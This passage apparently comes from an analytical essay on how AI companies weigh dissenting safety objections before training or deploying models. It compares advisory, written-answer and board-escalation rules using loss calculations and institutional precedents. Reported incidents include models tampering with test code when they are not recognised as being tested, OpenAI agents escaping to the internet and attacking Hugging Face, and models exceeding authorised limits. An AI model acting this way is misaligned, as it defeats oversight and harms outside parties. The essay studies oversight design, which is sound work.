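The table applies these rates to the same 1,000 models as before, of which 50 are unsafe. A wrongful approval again causes 49 times as much loss as a wrongful block, which causes a loss of d. The last row shows what would happen if every verdict of "do not proceed" stopped the project and the executive decided the other cases herself.

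| Effect of the dissent verdict | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful blocks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case against | 20 | 47.5 | 1,027.5d |
| Advice | 16 | 57 | 841d |
| "Do not proceed" always stops the project | 4 | 228 | 424d |

The advice prevents four wrongful approvals and causes about ten more wrongful blocks. At these stakes that is an improvement, because it cuts the total loss by 186.5d. Using the same verdicts to stop every project that drew an objection would cut the loss by 603.5d, more than three times as much.

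A binding objection does better here because a wrongful approval is so much worse than a wrongful block. If it were less than about 2.4 times as bad, the company would do best without the case against. Between about 2.4 and 14 times, advice gives the lowest loss of the three rules. Above about 14 times, the company should let the objection stop the project. Advice would therefore be the best rule for the month-long trial described earlier, where the ratio was four, but a poor one for full use of the model.

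The executive's judgement isn't good enough to outweigh the dissent author's objection, though in principle she could be right to overrule him if she knows things he doesn't. After he objects, the risk is 17.4%. Her own favourable view of the model should lower it, but to bring it below her 2% limit, she would have to form such a view more than ten times as often about safe models as about unsafe ones. Without his advice, she approves 95% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones, which is only 2.4 times as often.

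This can be hard to see in her overall record. Under the advisory rule she approves 909 models, of which 16 are unsafe, a risk of 1.8% that seems to meet her standard. But of the 183 she approves against the dissent author's verdict, 12 are unsafe, or 6.6%. A company that uses an advisory rule should therefore keep a separate record of approvals made against advice.

### Why a company might still prefer advice

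A dissent author who cannot stop the project may find it easier to be honest. He can write that he is worried but unsure, and the proposer can show him an embarrassing test result without giving him the power to end the project. Anthropic's earlier safety policy also created an incentive to withhold bad news, which advice avoids because it triggers nothing automatically.

Candour also depends on what happens to people who speak up. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). After their dismissal, the researchers had published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and to bodies including the Safety Advisory Group. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety, and warned that the dismissals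 could discourage other staff from speaking openly. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns.

Whichever account is right, a dissent author could get into the same kind of dispute, because he needs sensitive material to write a useful case and colleagues may disagree about where he can take it. The company should settle in advance what he may read, whom he may show it to and who can discipline him. Otherwise he may leave his best evidence out of the document, and the executive won't know that anything is missing.

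Advice is also fast. Reading a document and talking to its author might take the executive an afternoon, whereas convening a board could take weeks. The time saved matters when delay would hold up useful safety research, as it would in the running example.

A company in a hurry can waste that advantage. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned and then publicly criticised the company in October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought it needed, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and what happened with GPT-6.1 Astra supports that reply. Still, if the next launch always follows closely, the case against may never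 get more than an afternoon of reading.

The strongest argument for keeping the case advisory is that it leaves one person responsible. If seven board members approve a dangerous model, each can blame the other six. An executive who approves it alone after receiving a written warning can't easily blame anybody else or claim that nobody told her.

This works only if other people can later find out what she read. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they could discover that leadership had gone against its advisers. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to share its reasoning for the decision with the public, but this may tell outsiders much less about any disagreement. If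 only the adviser and the chief executive knew what the advice was, the company would lose most of the discipline that personal responsibility is supposed to bring.

An adviser who is ignored can resign. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for making smarter-than-human AI safe, left in May 2024 and said publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* mentions his departure and a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. A resignation like this can alert the public, but it also removes the critic from the next decision, so a company shouldn't rely on it as a regular safeguard.

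### Late filing, ritual reading and selective summaries

The easiest way to weaken advice is to make it late. The proposer could release the last test logs on Thursday for a decision on Monday, leaving the dissent author to write over a weekend. By then the company may have told customers the launch date, and the executive will see the objection as a disruption to a settled plan. The dissent author can also misuse timing by holding a serious finding until the final hour, when it will most alarm the executive and the proposer has no time to check it.

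A deadline helps if the clock starts when the dissent author receives the complete evidence and restarts after any material change. He should also report serious findings to the executive as soon as he has them, even if the full case comes later. She could still ignore him, but she would have to do so while it was still easy to change course.

Ritual reading is harder to detect. The executive opens the document, records that she has read it and approves the model as she always intended. In the worked example, the case against lowers her approval rate for models that drew objections from about 85% to about 80%. The dissent author writes 230 objections and changes 13 or 14 outcomes, so he could easily conclude that nobody reads them, even though his work is worth 186.5d to the company.

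A company that makes 20 decisions a year to train or deploy a model would expect fewer than five objections, so it would need many years of records to tell whether the executive approved 80% or 85% of the models that drew them. It could learn more by asking what else changed after she read each case, such as an extra test, a narrower list of permitted tasks or closer monitoring. If no project ever changes in any of these ways, she is probably not using the advice. Spending an hour with the dissent author before each decision would also help, because she could skim a document but would find it harder to ignore an argument made in person.

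An executive may also read carefully and still miss the objection, because somebody else has summarised it. In the proposer's briefing, "The model behaved worse whenever testers removed the clues that it was being tested" can become "some uncertainty remains about test recognition". The summary is true, but she would pass over it. An objection can fail to reach the people in charge without anyone lying, as when Mulloy did not tell senior NASA officials about the O-ring concerns before the Challenger launch.

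A group of advisers can lose an objection in the same way before its advice reaches leadership. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles the group's position when it needs a final decision, and the framework doesn't require the chair to pass on a minority's view. If four members favoured deployment and three opposed it, leadership could receive a plain recommendation to deploy without learning how closely the group was divided.

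The dissent author should therefore write his own summary, with the verdict in the first line and his best piece of evidence directly below it. He should send it straight to the executive. The proposer can attach comments but shouldn't be able to edit it. If an AI system prepares the executive's briefing, she should read the dissent author's summary first, especially when that system is closely related to the model under review.

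## When the decider must answer the case against in writing

An executive who only receives advice can ignore an awkward objection without anyone noticing. Under a written-answer rule, she can't approve the model until she has replied to each objection and signed the reply. She still judges whether her own reasons are good enough, so the burden of persuasion stays with the dissent author unless the company appoints someone else to check those reasons.

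### The procedure

The dissent author files a numbered list of objections, stating for each what could go wrong, the evidence for it and what would settle the matter. Objection 1 might be that the model tampered with test code three times as often after testers removed clues that it was being tested, and that the tasks proposed for it would give it the same opportunity.

The executive replies to each numbered objection. She accepts it, accepts part of it or rejects it, and gives her reasons. If she accepts it, she also says what will change before the model starts work. She might reply to objection 1 that the finding is sound, that the model will no longer edit test code, and that she will halt the project if reviewers find any tampering in the first month. The proposer can draft the reply, since he knows the details, but she has to sign it in her own name so that one person remains responsible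 for it.

The decider might have ten working days to reply. If she misses the deadline, the proposal should lapse, and the proposer should have to resubmit it with current evidence. If the project instead started automatically after ten days, her easiest option would be not to reply.

Someone outside both teams, such as the board's secretary, can check that every objection has a relevant answer, but shouldn't judge whether the answers are convincing. The dissent author shouldn't be able to keep returning answers until he is satisfied, because that would give him a veto. He could instead attach a one-page response to the record, after which the executive would be free to decide. If the company wants an independent expert to judge the executive's reasons, it should say so openly, because that expert would in effect become the decider for disputed projects.

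### Three institutions that require a written answer

In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at the American sites that make and store nuclear weapons material. The board sends recommendations to the Energy Secretary but can't give the Department of Energy orders. The Secretary has 45 days after a recommendation is published to accept or reject it in writing, in whole or in part, and the board can allow up to 45 more. If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the board can repeat or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasoning and report it to Congress.

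Rejecting a recommendation therefore takes more work than accepting it, and secretaries have accepted most of them at least in part. A Secretary who accepts must produce a plan, normally within 90 days, but the work can take far longer. In 1994, the board urged the department to stabilise plutonium and other dangerous materials left over from weapons production, and the Secretary accepted. In 2000, the board issued another recommendation because much of the work was behind schedule. An executive could likewise promise a safeguard in her reply and launch the model before the safeguard was built. The company should make any safeguard she relies on a condition of approval, so the model can't start work until the safeguard is in place.

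British ministers face a rule that can hold up their spending decisions. The top official in a government department is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way that this official considers irregular, improper, unworkable or poor value, the official must ask for a written order, known as a ministerial direction. The spending cannot go ahead until the minister signs. The official must then carry out the order, but the minister takes responsibility for it. The official also sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits the government, and the department normally publishes them. There is no fixed deadline, but a minister who wants the money spent has good reason to act quickly.

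The minister doesn't have to persuade anybody. In June 2015, Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, objected to a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable children. Two ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed in early August, within days of receiving the money. In April 2022, Matthew Rycroft of the Home Office objected to a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. He thought there was not enough evidence of a deterrent effect to show that the plan was good value. The Home Secretary, Priti Patel, directed him to go ahead. A new government cancelled the scheme in July 2024, after four people had gone to Rwanda voluntarily, and put its cost at £700 million.

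These cases are well known because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often the officials are right. We also can't measure how well the rule works by counting directions, because the count would leave out ministers who changed a plan to avoid signing one, and the rule may do the most good by prompting those changes. The two cases do show that some ministers will sign even when they know the public will read the objection.

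Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board of outsiders who review its decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding. Meta can reject the board's wider recommendations, but has promised to respond to them publicly within 60 days. In December 2022, the board made 32 recommendations about a programme that gave celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before Meta removed their posts. Meta said it would carry out 26 of them in full or in part. In June 2023, the board told Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend his accounts.

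The Oversight Board also keeps its own record of what happens to each recommendation, and separates changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information from changes that Meta only reports. This guards against the company conveniently claiming that it already does what the critic wants.

| Who objects | Who must answer, and by when | Does the disputed activity wait? | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
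| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The Energy Secretary, within 45 days, or up to 90 if the board agrees | No | The board can insist once, and the Secretary must then report a final decision to Congress |
| A British department's accounting officer | The minister, with no fixed deadline | Yes | The minister signs a direction, and the official carries it out |
| Meta's Oversight Board, when it makes a recommendation | Meta, within 60 days | No | The board can criticise the refusal in public |

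The company in the running example could combine the British default, under which nothing happens until somebody signs, with the American duty to give reasons. It could also check whether promised changes have been made, as the Oversight Board does. None of the three institutions lets the critic decide whether the answer is good enough.

### Anthropic's external review

Anthropic already has outsiders criticise some of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Under the July 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of its directors. Reviewers need expertise in testing AI for dangerous abilities and reasons to be candid. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved can't have close personal relationships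 with anyone who works there.

Anthropic must commission a review if it concludes that a model crosses its threshold for automated research and the public version of its report on that model omits too much for outsiders to judge the conclusion. The trust can also request a review, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April along with the trust's right to approve reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) observed that the trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report, and said he would at least use it for the next one. Anthropic can still commission reviews that nobody has requested.

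Reviewers receive a nearly complete report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments must cover whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where the reviewers disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. Reviewers also judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold the information it did. Anthropic's executives will normally approve the report before the reviewers finish. The company says it will try to have reviews completed before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later.

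The rules for external review don't require Anthropic to answer the reviewers' criticisms. A later Risk Report must explain changes in safeguards and missed safety goals, but it doesn't have to address those criticisms either. Anthropic could therefore publish a report, receive a damaging review and keep using the model without saying why it disagreed.

In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic asked an internal team and METR to review its assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, and published their reviews with the report (Anthropic, 2025). According to Anthropic, METR's questions revealed internal miscommunication about whether training might discourage models from disclosing harmful plans in their written reasoning. Anthropic also said that working with METR sped up some changes in its practices. A critic's questions can therefore improve a company's conduct even when everyone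 agrees that the risk is low.

In March 2026, METR published reviews of two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about the tests of the model's behaviour, which it thought might be weaker evidence because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. The tests had also missed some minor misconduct. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the later version.

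METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) provides the clearest record of how a company might answer a critic. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research well enough to be dangerous. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest risk that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. Five employees initially gave a less reassuring answer. After following up with them, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that it fell short.

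METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and supplied two final versions on 27 April. In one, METR reviewed the report as it stood, and in the other it allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In the first, METR listed nine disagreements and graded five significant and four minor. The expected corrections removed only two. Anthropic was to acknowledge the employee who hadn't answered directly, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements.

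The other seven points remained, including four significant ones. METR doubted that employees could judge such questions accurately. It also thought AI might speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. Correcting two wording errors was worthwhile but left the argument almost as weak as before, and METR still thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A rule requiring a reply to every numbered point would have made Anthropic either explain why it disagreed with the other seven or say that it didn't disagree.

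METR still agreed with the conclusion, because it had tested the model and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research. Before deployment, neither a dissent author nor the executive in the running example would have that experience to draw on. If the same weak survey came to the executive, she would have to answer the objection with new evidence or narrow the project.

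METR also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future. A dissent author would have the same problem if the company could suppress his objections, so the executive shouldn't be able to withdraw either his list or her own reply.

### When explanations become boilerplate

In many countries, listed companies must follow each rule in the corporate governance code or explain why they haven't. A company might explain why the same person is both chairman and chief executive. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004 in *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010). The companies increasingly followed the code, but those that didn't often gave standard explanations with little about their own circumstances.

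The European Commission reported a similar problem in its 2011 green paper *The EU corporate governance framework*. According to a study it had commissioned, more than 60% of the explanations for departing from a code were inadequate. Some companies said only that they had departed from the code, and others gave only a general or limited reason.

Shareholders are supposed to judge these explanations, but a small shareholder gains little from studying one, and an investor who is making money may not care. The executive's readers have a stronger reason to care, because they might have to work with a dangerous model. But if nobody is assigned to read her replies, she may soon start reusing last month's. The secretary should be able to compare replies across projects and return any that could apply equally well to a different model.

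### When having to give reasons improves a decision

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on whether people think better when they expect to justify themselves. They found that only some kinds of accountability reliably produce more careful, self-critical thinking. People are most likely to think this way when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, pay more attention to how people reached the decision than to its result, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

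It matters a great deal when the decider learns that she must answer in writing. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence from a murder case in different orders. Those who didn't have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to what they read first, and so did those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. People who knew beforehand did not show this bias. Someone who has already made up her mind may use the written answer to defend her opinion instead of testing it.

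This is a serious problem for a written-answer rule, because the rule asks for reasons at the end of a project, when the executive may already have heard the proposer's plans for months and promised the model to several research teams. The company should tell her at the start that she will have to answer objections, and she should read the case against before she gives any view on approval. She probably also knows whether the chief executive wants the project to go ahead. If he is her main reader, she has an incentive to write what he wants to hear, so the reply should also go to people with no stake in the launch.

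The experiments are only indirect evidence about companies, because their subjects were often students with little at stake, who didn't have a bonus or a year's work that depended on one answer. But the example of 1,000 models shows how much the loss depends on how writing affects the decider's choices. Under the advisory rule, the loss was 841d. Suppose that writing replies makes her approve 15% of the unsafe models that draw objections instead of 30%, and 80% of the safe ones instead of 90%. There would be 10 wrongful approvals and 76 wrongful blocks, a loss of 566d. But if defending her decisions in writing made her as ready to approve as she would have been with no case against, the loss would be 1,027.5d, and the company would do better under the advisory rule.

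### What the signatory has to lose

The decider's signature matters only if a bad reply could hurt her. Suppose that launching the model is worth 10 to her personally, in money and reputation, and that she would lose 40 if people later found out she had signed a reply she knew was inadequate. If the chance of exposure is 20%, her expected penalty is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the 10 she gains, so she is still better off signing. At 30%, the expected penalty rises to 12 and she is worse off. The break-even point is 25%, since 0.25 × 40 = 10.

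A company that reviews the decider's reply only after a disaster may never reach 25%. After "do not proceed", the model has a 17.4% chance of being unsafe. Even if every unsafe model caused visible harm and every investigation found the bad reply, her expected penalty would be only about 7, so signing would still be in her interest.

Auditing some replies regardless of what happens to the model would change this. If auditors pick one reply in ten at random and always recognise a bad one, she escapes only when the model turns out to be safe and they don't pick hers. The probability of that is 0.826 × 0.9, or about 74.3%, so the chance of exposure rises to 25.7% and the expected penalty to 10.3, just enough to make signing unprofitable. Real auditors would miss some bad replies, so the company would have to audit more than one in ten.

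It could also reduce what she gains. If her bonus didn't depend on the launch and going ahead were worth only 5 to her, a 12.5% chance of exposure would be enough to deter her. This may be easier than increasing the penalty, particularly if exposure would come years later. If she discounts a distant penalty by half, a loss of 40 deters her no more than an immediate loss of 20, and the break-even chance for a gain of 10 rises to 50%.

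Penalties must be for dishonest or careless replies, not for bad outcomes. An executive can weigh a serious objection fairly, reject it for good reasons and still be unlucky. If she expects punishment whenever a model fails, she will stop approving even safe models, or persuade a junior colleague to sign in her place. Auditors should therefore judge the reply by what she knew when she wrote it.

### Vague replies, selective answers and too many objections

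An executive can technically comply with the rule by replying, "We take this concern seriously and have robust monitoring in place." Nothing that happens later could show that reply to be wrong. The rule should require her to state, for each objection she rejects, what finding would change her mind and who will look for it. An auditor could check a reply such as "Reviewers will check 200 of the model's code changes by hand, and I will withdraw approval if they find one act of sabotage." A long reply isn't evidence of effort, since an AI system can draft pages in seconds.

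She can also write at length about the easy objections and say little about the hard ones. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, accused Anthropic of something similar. On 10 August 2026, he wrote to the company about incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests, and Anthropic replied two weeks later. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) said it had failed to fully answer most of his questions. He said the reply hadn't addressed how often models used inside the company had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic did assure him that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour, but he objected that outsiders couldn't check this without the logs. This is only Casar's side, and a company may have sound reasons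 for keeping security logs private. He could only ask again, with a new deadline of 15 September, and Anthropic didn't need his consent to carry on.

The dissent author can make selective answers harder by marking up to three objections as decisive, meaning that any one alone would justify his verdict. The executive should quote each of these exactly before replying, so that she can't answer a weaker version. The secretary should refuse to register the reply if it leaves any of the three unanswered. If an answer depends on secret evidence, the executive can put it in a restricted annex that the dissent author and the auditors can read.

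The dissent author can abuse the rule too, by filing more objections than anyone could answer. Answering sixty objections at two hours each would take the executive 120 hours, or three working weeks, and the project would have to wait. The dissent author would have gained a temporary veto without persuading anybody. He might do this deliberately, or because he is afraid of leaving out the one objection that later proves right.

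Too many objections can also make the decision worse. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from useful information, such as how many hours each student studied, mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details made people rely less on the useful information, and the effect was stronger among those who had to justify their predictions. An executive who must answer every objection may likewise give trivial ones too much weight and serious ones too little.

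A limit of ten numbered objections would reduce the decider's work to about 20 hours. The dissent author could put the rest in an appendix that she may read but needn't answer. He should grade each objection by how far it would change the conclusion, as METR did with its significant and minor issues. Objections based on evidence that appears after he files shouldn't count toward the limit, because otherwise the proposer could withhold a bad test result until he had used all ten.

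## When the case against sends the decision to a board

Under a written-answer rule, the executive can give a weak reply and approve the model anyway, because nobody else judges whether the reply is good enough. Under an escalation rule, the board of seven judges the reply whenever the objection is serious, and the project cannot proceed until four members support it.

### The procedure

A verdict of "do not proceed" is a simple trigger for board review because nobody has to interpret it. The dissent author files it, and the board's secretary passes it to the members within a day. Neither the executive nor the proposer should decide whether an objection is serious enough to send to the board, since the board might stop their plan. The company can add triggers that don't depend on the dissent author, such as any request to let a model train its successor. It can also let any two board members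 require a review.

The executive still answers the objections in writing and decides first. If she rejects the project, it ends. If she approves it, the board receives the safety case, the full case against and her answers, and members can ask for the underlying logs. The dissent author writes his own summary and speaks to the board without the proposer in the room. A page of facts that both sides accept would save the members from spending much of the meeting working out where the two sides disagree.

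The board might have fifteen working days to vote. If it doesn't meet in time, the project stays on hold, and the executive can approve only smaller steps that the dissent author doesn't oppose. The project needs four votes however many members attend, so a member who stays away in effect votes against it, and the proposer has a reason to press for a full meeting.

### Who gets to pull the trigger

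At Anthropic, the board normally learns of a decision after the executives have made it. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, staff experts draft a Risk Report, and the company collects internal criticism of any weak methods, gaps in the analysis or missing evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders for criticism too. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will train or deploy. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

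Sending both bodies the criticism itself is useful, but they receive it only for information. Directors who dislike what they read can press the executives to change course, but if they do nothing, the approval stands.

When the argument about rivals, which Anthropic calls marginal-risk analysis, "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, and silence from either is no longer enough.

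The policy doesn't assign the board or the trust to decide what counts as a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer is generally responsible for interpreting the policy, and he is also one of the two people whose decision would need approval. Anthropic handles a similar question better elsewhere in the policy, where a Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks it is. If the same rule applied to "major role", the board could take over a decision that the executives would have preferred to keep.

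Timing is also a problem. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model, and reviews some internal deployments in the next report, after they have begun. In the running example, the new model could have been doing alignment research for months before the board read about it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability, which they think would be a relatively small burden. That would involve the board earlier, but it could bring back the old incentive not to declare that a model has reached that level.

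Anthropic's staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly update on these reports. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must be among those who receive it. This process helps an employee who thinks somebody broke the rules, but it does little for one who thinks the executives followed the rules and made the wrong decision.

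NASA lets the objector start the escalation himself. Under its formal dissent process, someone who thinks an important decision is wrong can ask more senior managers to review it. The two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice of the dispute, so a manager can't hide the objection from his boss's boss. If the objector is still dissatisfied, he can appeal all the way to NASA's administrator.

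Escalation doesn't always pause the work, however. When NASA's independent technical authorities disagree with a project manager, the two sides are supposed to settle the matter first if they can, but the manager may proceed at his own risk in the meantime, as long as he informs the next level. A company that copied this provision would lose most of the protection escalation provides when a few weeks of use could do irreversible harm.

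Even when a dissent reaches the top, the people there may overrule it. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. Michael Griffin, the administrator, approved the launch. They accepted his decision partly because the crew could have taken refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right about the odds, but he made the decision knowing what his experts thought.

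The European Union requires far more than one objector. When the European Commission proposes a law, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that the matter should be left to individual countries. Each country has two votes, split between its chambers if its parliament has two. Objections worth a third of the votes, or a quarter for certain proposals on policing and criminal justice, raise a "yellow card". The Commission must then review the proposal but can keep it if it gives reasons. On most ordinary legislation, objections worth a majority of the votes raise an "orange card". If the Commission still keeps the proposal, either 55% of the governments in the Council or a majority of votes cast in the European Parliament can defeat it by agreeing with the objection.

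National parliaments have raised three yellow cards. In 2012 the European Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike, while denying that the parliaments' objection was correct. It kept its 2013 proposal for a European public prosecutor, which a group of willing countries adopted in 2017, and its 2016 proposal on the pay of workers posted abroad, which became law in 2018. Because a yellow card sends the question back to the body that made the proposal, it works more like a demand for a written answer. Only an orange card moves the decision to somebody else, and its threshold is so high that the parliaments have never reached it. A company with one dissent author should therefore let a single serious objection reach the board.

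### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board oversight committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

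Here too, a decision stands if the board does nothing. The board may also reverse it too late, after the model has done damage that is hard to undo.

The committee seems to have gained stronger powers in October 2025, when OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of that restructuring, describes the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require safeguards or halt a release, and it has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which actions need approval, so outsiders can't tell when the company must ask the committee first and when the committee has to notice a problem and step in.

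The committee has used some of its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee can slow a release. We don't know which models it delayed or why, so we can't tell whether it has ever stopped something the executives badly wanted to do.

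A power over releases doesn't cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal security test. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team had noticed. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the security tests three days later. The attack followed, and another week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were behind it.

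If staff had been required to tell the committee whenever a model got onto the internet without permission, the committee would have heard in May, some six weeks before the attack. It is not public whether anyone did tell it. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. By late July the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, according to a spokesperson quoted by Shah (2026) in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*. OpenAI's technical report on the attack includes a plan to centralise and strengthen incident response, but that would help the committee only if the new process requires someone to alert it.

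The committee's part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is just as unclear. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports the delay without mentioning the committee. The committee may have insisted on the delay, or the executives may have decided on it before the committee had to insist.

### What a second vote adds

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of screening projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each reviewer in turn approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. If each of two independent reviewers approves a project with probability p, it passes the hierarchy with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

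Suppose two reviewers each approve 40% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones, as the executive does without a case against. A hierarchy lets through 16% of the unsafe models and about 90% of the safe ones, while a polyarchy lets through 64% and 99.75%. If a wrongful approval is 49 times as bad as a wrongful block, the loss over the same 1,000 models as before is 485d under the hierarchy and 1,570d under the polyarchy. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the polyarchy would do better, with a loss of 34d compared with 101d under the hierarchy.

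A company can create a polyarchy by accident if it lets the proposer appeal to the board after the executive turns him down, because he then has two chances to get the project approved. When the stakes are this high, a project should need the board's approval as well as the executive's, and the executive's refusal should be final until the proposer comes back with a safer project or new evidence.

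Now suppose that only a verdict of "do not proceed" sends an approved project to the board. The verdict rates are still 80% and 20%, and the executive judges models as she would without the dissent author. A majority of the seven members passes 12.6% of unsafe models and 96.7% of safe ones, which is what happens if each member independently supports 30% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones. The overall approval rates are

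unsafe models: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 40% × 12.6% = 12.0%

safe models: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 95% × 96.7% = 94.4%.

The board cuts the share of unsafe models that are approved from 40% to 12.0% and blocks very few safe ones. The table also shows two other ways to use the same board.

| Role of the board | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful blocks | Total loss | Board votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no case against | 20 | 47.5 | 1,027.5d | 0 |
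| After "do not proceed", the board decides instead of the executive | 9 | 44 | 487d | 230 |
| After "do not proceed", the executive and the board must both approve | 6 | 53.5 | 348d | 197 |
| The executive and the board must both approve every project | 2.5 | 78 | 201d | 923 |

Requiring approval from both the executive and the board is better than replacing the executive's approval with the board's, because the executive catches some unsafe models that the board would pass. It also keeps her responsible. If difficult cases went to the board alone, she could welcome an objection as a way to avoid deciding.

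Escalation even beats letting every objection stop the project here, which lost 424d, because the board releases most of the safe models that a binding objection would block.

These results depend heavily on the judgments being independent. The calculation assumes that, among unsafe models, those that fool the executive are no more likely than the others to fool the board or get past the dissent author, and that no board member's vote influences another's. In practice, the executive, the board and the dissent author all read the same safety case. If the model has manipulated a crucial test and nobody has noticed, eight people may make the same mistake.

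The total loss also depends on whether objections reach the board. If people suppress half the triggers for unsafe models, only 40% of those models draw "do not proceed". Wrongful approvals then rise to 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 40% × 12.6%, or 26.0% of unsafe models, and the total loss roughly doubles to 691d.

A board that receives every objection does equally badly if it follows the executive in half the cases and judges the rest for itself. The company then also approves 26.0% of unsafe models. Protecting the trigger that sends objections to the board is therefore not enough if the members have no way of disagreeing with the people who brief them.

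### Boards that depend on managers

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain why a board might follow its managers in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what happens. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. A superior who learns enough picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate has learned enough, the superior accepts his recommendation, because their interests overlap somewhat and choosing blindly could be disastrous. If neither has learned enough, they do nothing.

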